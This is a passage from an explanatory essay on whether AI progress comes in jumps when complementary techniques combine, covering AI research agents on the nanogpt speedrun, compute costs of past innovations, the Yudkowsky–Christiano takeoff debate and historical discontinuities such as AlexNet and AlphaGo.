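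Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30 percent of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five steps earlier. They regard this as wasted effort. Some of it could be useful, because a search would also restore deleted lines to retest an old idea in a new combination, but the count doesn't show how often that happened.

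### Agents that return to their failures

The company Prime Intellect has run the largest public experiments on how AI agents handle such failures. The task is a contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, mostly by changing the optimiser.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at stacking known methods but seldom tried removing any. When the company had them run leave-one-out tests and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been hurting performance. A change that helped when the agent added it can become harmful after later changes.

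The agents also gave up on some ideas too early, such as when they tried a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect gives an example from the first round: SOAP, an optimiser that accounts for how a layer's gradients vary together. By the last round, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for some layers. The records don't show whether it succeeded because of better settings or because the agents combined it with different techniques.

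In August, a second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 2,920. Most models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The company attributes the gap largely to how the models ran and interpreted experiments.

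Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one run, or took their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models treated a failure as specific to the recipe they had tested, and tried the idea again when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tried under an older recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them redundant.

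When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. A stepwise rule excludes this search for strict complements. One late retest gained 31 steps, about 5 percent of Fable 5's total improvement. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so a gap of that size between models would be little evidence that one was better. But the agents had to confirm each record with eight training runs, so a record was unlikely to be due to luck.

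Diagnosis helped with individual failures. After Kimi K3 got a very bad loss of 4.79 with SOAP, it reproduced the problem on a small artificial task and found that the updates were almost at right angles to the gradient. A fix lowered the loss to 3.57, but Muon's was 3.31. K3 then dropped SOAP, and losing to Muon even after the fix was a much better reason to do so than the original failure.

### What past innovations cost to test

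Cheap experiments could have found many of the techniques in current language models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. Half would have fitted within the computation used to train GPT-2. Half would also have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The range is wide:

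| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Screening pairs is feasible with these amounts of compute. Thirty techniques form 435 pairs, and dividing the Transformer paper's total compute among them gives each pair about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly nine times as many as the smallest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling curves.

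Such a screen would miss scale-dependent methods, and some of its winners would fail in larger models. The contest that Prime Intellect used also has a track in which people compete on training time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 77 successive records there between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR cautions that what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion.

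Barnett's figures also cover only published successes, leaving out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the ideas in large models. But researchers with less computing power would probably have used less, so the figures are not the minimum needed. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, partly because researchers have had more hardware.

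For techniques that need a partner, the most important omission is the compute used to develop the partner. DeepSeek's newer method of spreading work evenly among a model's experts took 2.8 × 10²¹ operations to develop, but it is useful only in models with mixture-of-experts layers. The experiments behind DeepSeek's version of those layers took about 40 times as many operations.

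## Whether combinations make AI progress jump

If AI needs several parts that are useless separately, there could be no visible progress for years and then a jump. A jump also requires that the last part work well when it is introduced, and that no rival method already do the job nearly as well. AlexNet and AlphaGo each put their field several years ahead of its earlier trend. Nobody has measured how much of the recent progress in AI came from combinations.

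### The argument for a leap

Suppose a system needs five parts and does nothing until it has them all. Researchers find each part independently, after a random wait that averages ten years. On average they find the first part after 2 years, the fourth after 13 and the fifth after 23. For the last ten years the system lacks only one part, yet it scores no better than it did at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues along these lines in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He denies that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights must be 95 percent as capable as a later one with all 20. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. One of his AI examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He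 says that its pieces had precedents scattered around the field and that only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

Feedback can produce a threshold too. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which releases more neutrons. Yudkowsky compares an average of 0.999 successors per neutron with an average of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons shrink to practically none in the first case and grow to about 22 million in the second. He thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

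*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) bases its case for a leap in AI progress on one missing idea. Steven Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm, which language models lack and somebody will eventually find. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning system. People invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to its design.

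Byrnes expects that whatever could keep such an AI from superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) would also keep it from doing any useful work, so little would be left to fix by the time it did anything impressive. He guesses that the remaining research would take 0 to 30 person-years, over two years at most. He compares this to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

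Others use a similar premise to argue for a long wait. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have few of them. Abram Demski replies in the same exchange that researchers can fix one gap after another, because they can always try again after a failure. This works best if each fix improves something they can measure. If the techniques work only when all of them are present, fixing one gap out of five doesn't raise any score, so researchers could easily abandon a correct fix.

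### The gradual reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Yudkowsky answers section by section in the debate, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, a slightly worse one will already be transforming the world. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He accepts that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains, but says that evolution did not select for usefulness. AI developers do aim for it, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

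Yudkowsky gives the analogy of an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation. De and Smith's 100-layer network, which learned nothing without normalisation or a substitute for it, fits that description. Christiano answers that this will happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already made the easy improvements.

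Christiano attributes AlphaGo's leap to investment. He thinks a field can leap when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, because little effort has gone into it before. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI becomes extremely powerful, which would leave few easy gains. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

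The economist Robin Hanson had defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2008, arguing that technologies build on one another over decades through many small innovations. If improvements of equal size arrive at random, averaging 100 a year, a typical year's progress differs from the average by about 10 percent. With an average of only four a year, it differs by about 50 percent. Hanson's argument therefore depends on innovations being numerous, small and useful without each other. The factorial tests of language-model changes mostly support that for refinements to an existing design, but they provide little evidence about how a new design begins.

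Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where they would be enormously profitable. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But he argues that smooth progress also needs an explanation. Some obstacle that is slow to remove would have to keep an already impressive AI from becoming superintelligent. He identifies one for language models, their reliance on data and computing power, but cannot see what it would be for the kind of AI he expects.

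### What a leap requires

Strict complements do not guarantee a jump. If a system's output equals the lowest of five inputs, and all five improve by 10% a year, the output also improves by 10% a year. A jump happens when one input goes from almost nothing to good in a single step while the others are already high. Shortcut connections could arrive that suddenly because they take little code and no extra parameters, whereas datasets and computing power usually grow gradually.

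A combination can greatly improve a method but barely raise the best score in the field if a rival method already performs nearly as well. In the 2020 diffusion experiment, the right pair of changes cut the FID from 13.22 to 3.17. Ho, Jain and Abbeel list a GAN that had already reached 3.26, so the record for unlabelled CIFAR-10 images improved by only 0.09. Similarly, the Vision Transformer with 307 million parameters gained more than 10 points when trained on the largest dataset instead of the smallest, but the best score rose by only half a point when an even bigger version overtook the residual network.

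Christiano predicts this pattern more generally. When AI overtakes people at a task, he expects the rate of progress to change quickly but the level of performance to change little at first. The best available method sets the level, so a new method that improves faster takes over only once it has caught up.

The argument for gradual progress also rests on a weak premise, that a poor version of each crucial part is good enough for someone to notice and pay for. This is true of replay and target networks, since each raised scores without the other, but not of depth without shortcuts, because the extra layers made networks worse. Christiano could answer that shallower networks still worked and kept the field's scores rising in the meantime, as they did on ImageNet, but this answer is weaker where no such fallback exists.

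### AlexNet and AlphaGo against the earlier trends

The winning entries in the ImageNet competition had these error rates under its five-guess rule:

| Year | Error (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 |
| 2011 | 25.8 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3 |
| 2013 | 11.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7 |
| 2015 (residual networks) | 3.6 |

The error fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and by 10.5 points in AlexNet's year. At the earlier pace, a fall of 10.5 points would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet came about three and a half years early. If the pace is measured as a percentage fall per year instead, AlexNet came about five years early.

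Two contests are weak evidence of a trend, though. The 2012 runner-up had an error of 26.2 percent, no better than the previous year's winner. If the older methods had stalled, they would never have reached 15.3 percent. The pace after 2012 also matters more to a forecaster than the size of the break. Over the next three years the error fell by 77 percent, which nobody could have predicted by adding three and a half years to the old trend line.

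For Go, Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 and the single-machine AlphaGo at 2,890. The 961-point gap is about four amateur grades, at roughly 230 points each. Go programs had climbed from about 1 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2012, then hardly improved until AlphaGo. That averages a little under one grade a year over the six years to 2015, so the single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone equals about five years of earlier progress. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was rated 3,739, which by the same calculation is a lead of about nine years.

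These figures are rough. They would be about half as large if measured against the fast climb before 2012, and would have no limit if measured against the flat years that followed. They also include the effect of DeepMind's much larger spending on people and chips, which is Christiano's explanation for the jump.

AlphaGo without its value network would have given some warning of the full system's strength. With only the policy network and playouts, it had a rating of 2,416, about two grades above Crazy Stone. A group that had built only this version would have set a record and shown everyone that neural networks helped.

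### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* also measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. It calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more. By the estimates above, AlexNet and AlphaGo both fall short of moderate, though the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol comes close.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 case studies and found that 20 of them had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. Fifteen had a jump worth at least a century. In all, 63 separate events produced 88 jumps, but only ten events made a large jump that also clearly diverged from the past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of these ten as contributing more to some measure than another century of progress would have. They include the first nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's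 examples.

Twenty out of 38 is too high to use as a base rate, because the researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain a jump. A forecaster also needs a rate per year. If the average trend covered a century (an assumed figure), 88 jumps in 38 trends would mean one per trend every 43 years. An ordinary technology should have fewer. The count also mixes causes, since a jump can come from a new physical principle or one unusually large project as easily as from adding a missing technique.

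### One benchmark and the average of many

A jump on one benchmark can barely show in an average. Suppose an index averages scores on 50 benchmarks, and in one year 49 of the scores rise by 5 points and the other rises by 40. The index rises by 5.7 points, compared with 5 if every score had risen by 5.

An average can look smooth even when every benchmark in it jumps. Suppose each of the 50 benchmarks goes from 0 to 100 in one step, at a random time within the same ten years. About five jump in a typical year, so the index rises by about 10 points a year, give or take 4. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that progress was gradual, even though people who needed one particular ability would have waited years and then got all of it at once.

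But if the same missing part is holding back scores on every benchmark, adding it would make them all jump together, and the index would jump too. Byrnes predicts something like this because he expects one algorithm to learn every kind of work. The smooth averages so far suggest that past bottlenecks differed from task to task, or that shared ones eased slowly, but they can't rule out a shared bottleneck that nobody has yet removed.

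Benchmark scores can also jump without a jump in the underlying skill. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it solves 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. The steps are strict complements, meaning that one wrong step fails the whole problem, so steady improvement in one skill can look like a new skill.

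Economic output cannot settle the dispute either. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption keep most inventions from affecting it. Until then, a smooth graph of output would fit his view as well as Christiano's.

### Rival accounts of recent progress

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in language-model algorithms has been "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They extrapolate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72 percent of the gain through 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

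However, a rare invention need not make performance jump. Switching to the Transformer cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. Those budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, so the saving was equivalent to roughly three years of growth. The rest of the Transformer's advantage came gradually, as budgets rose.

Forethought points out that a method whose advantage grows with computing power causes a bigger jump if researchers find it late. If they had missed the Transformer until 2023, the field would have gained a factor of several hundred at once. So progress could also jump without a missing partner technique, if a discovery is delayed for long enough while computing budgets grow.

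*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) likewise gives most of the credit to the Transformer. Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it for $73. He suggests this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data.

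Multiplying the four factors assumes that they are independent. If better data helped the newer algorithm more than it would have helped the old one, part of the saving would come from combining the two, and no single split would be correct. Byrnes presents the split only as plausible and didn't test it.

Byrnes takes this history as mild support for a sudden takeoff. If researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after a major idea, a new kind of AI would not need decades of refinement. But language models needed years of growth in data and computing power to reach their current abilities. The history supports a sudden takeoff only if the next kind of AI needs much less of both, as he expects.

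Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026) that data accounts for most pretraining progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a large comparison whose creators found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while their own dataset was about 10 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer datasets could matter more, and cite Patel and Han. Data could also help mainly in combination with another technique, just as the benefit of mid-training for Llama appeared mainly after reinforcement learning.

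Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and measure how well a model predicts text, so their total leaves out the later training that made models better at reasoning. They cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

None of these accounts isolates combinations as the cause. Gundlach and colleagues come closest, because they measured some changes separately and together, but only in small models. To isolate the effect in frontier models, a developer would have to retrain an old model with each new ingredient, including the data and the later reinforcement learning, both alone and in combination. No laboratory has published such a test.

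### What a forecaster can do

Forecasting one input correctly is not enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010 and that this would bring human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had a graph only for computing power, and Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on knowledge of algorithms and on how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge.

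A forecast should therefore cover a wider range than a trend line suggests, in both directions. If an ability may depend on a missing part, the forecast should include a substantial chance of no progress for years and a substantial chance of rapid success.

Counting the unsolved bottlenecks helps more than watching the score. Suppose an ability needs every one of its missing parts, and each takes an average of five years to find, independently of the others. The chance of having them all is then:

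| Parts still missing | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 65% |
| 2 | 11% | 40% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% | 86% |

When researchers solve two of the three bottlenecks, the chance of success within two years rises from 4 to 33 percent. The benchmark score may still be zero, so a forecaster who looks only at scores can miss the change. One who follows only promising ideas overestimates the near-term odds, because even a brilliant new part barely raises them while two others are missing.

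The calculation needs adjusting in practice. Researchers often find a way around a missing part, which shortens the wait, but there are usually also bottlenecks that nobody has noticed, which lengthen it. If an incomplete version would be useful, as half of AlphaGo would have been, gradual improvement is a better guess than a jump.

A failed idea is worth retesting when a new method might fix what made it fail, so it helps to keep a list of failed ideas and why they failed. Deep networks in reinforcement learning would have been on such a list for years before Wang and colleagues reached a thousand layers. A forecaster without a laboratory can keep the same list and raise an old idea's estimated chance of success when a suitable method appears, before any benchmark scores improve.
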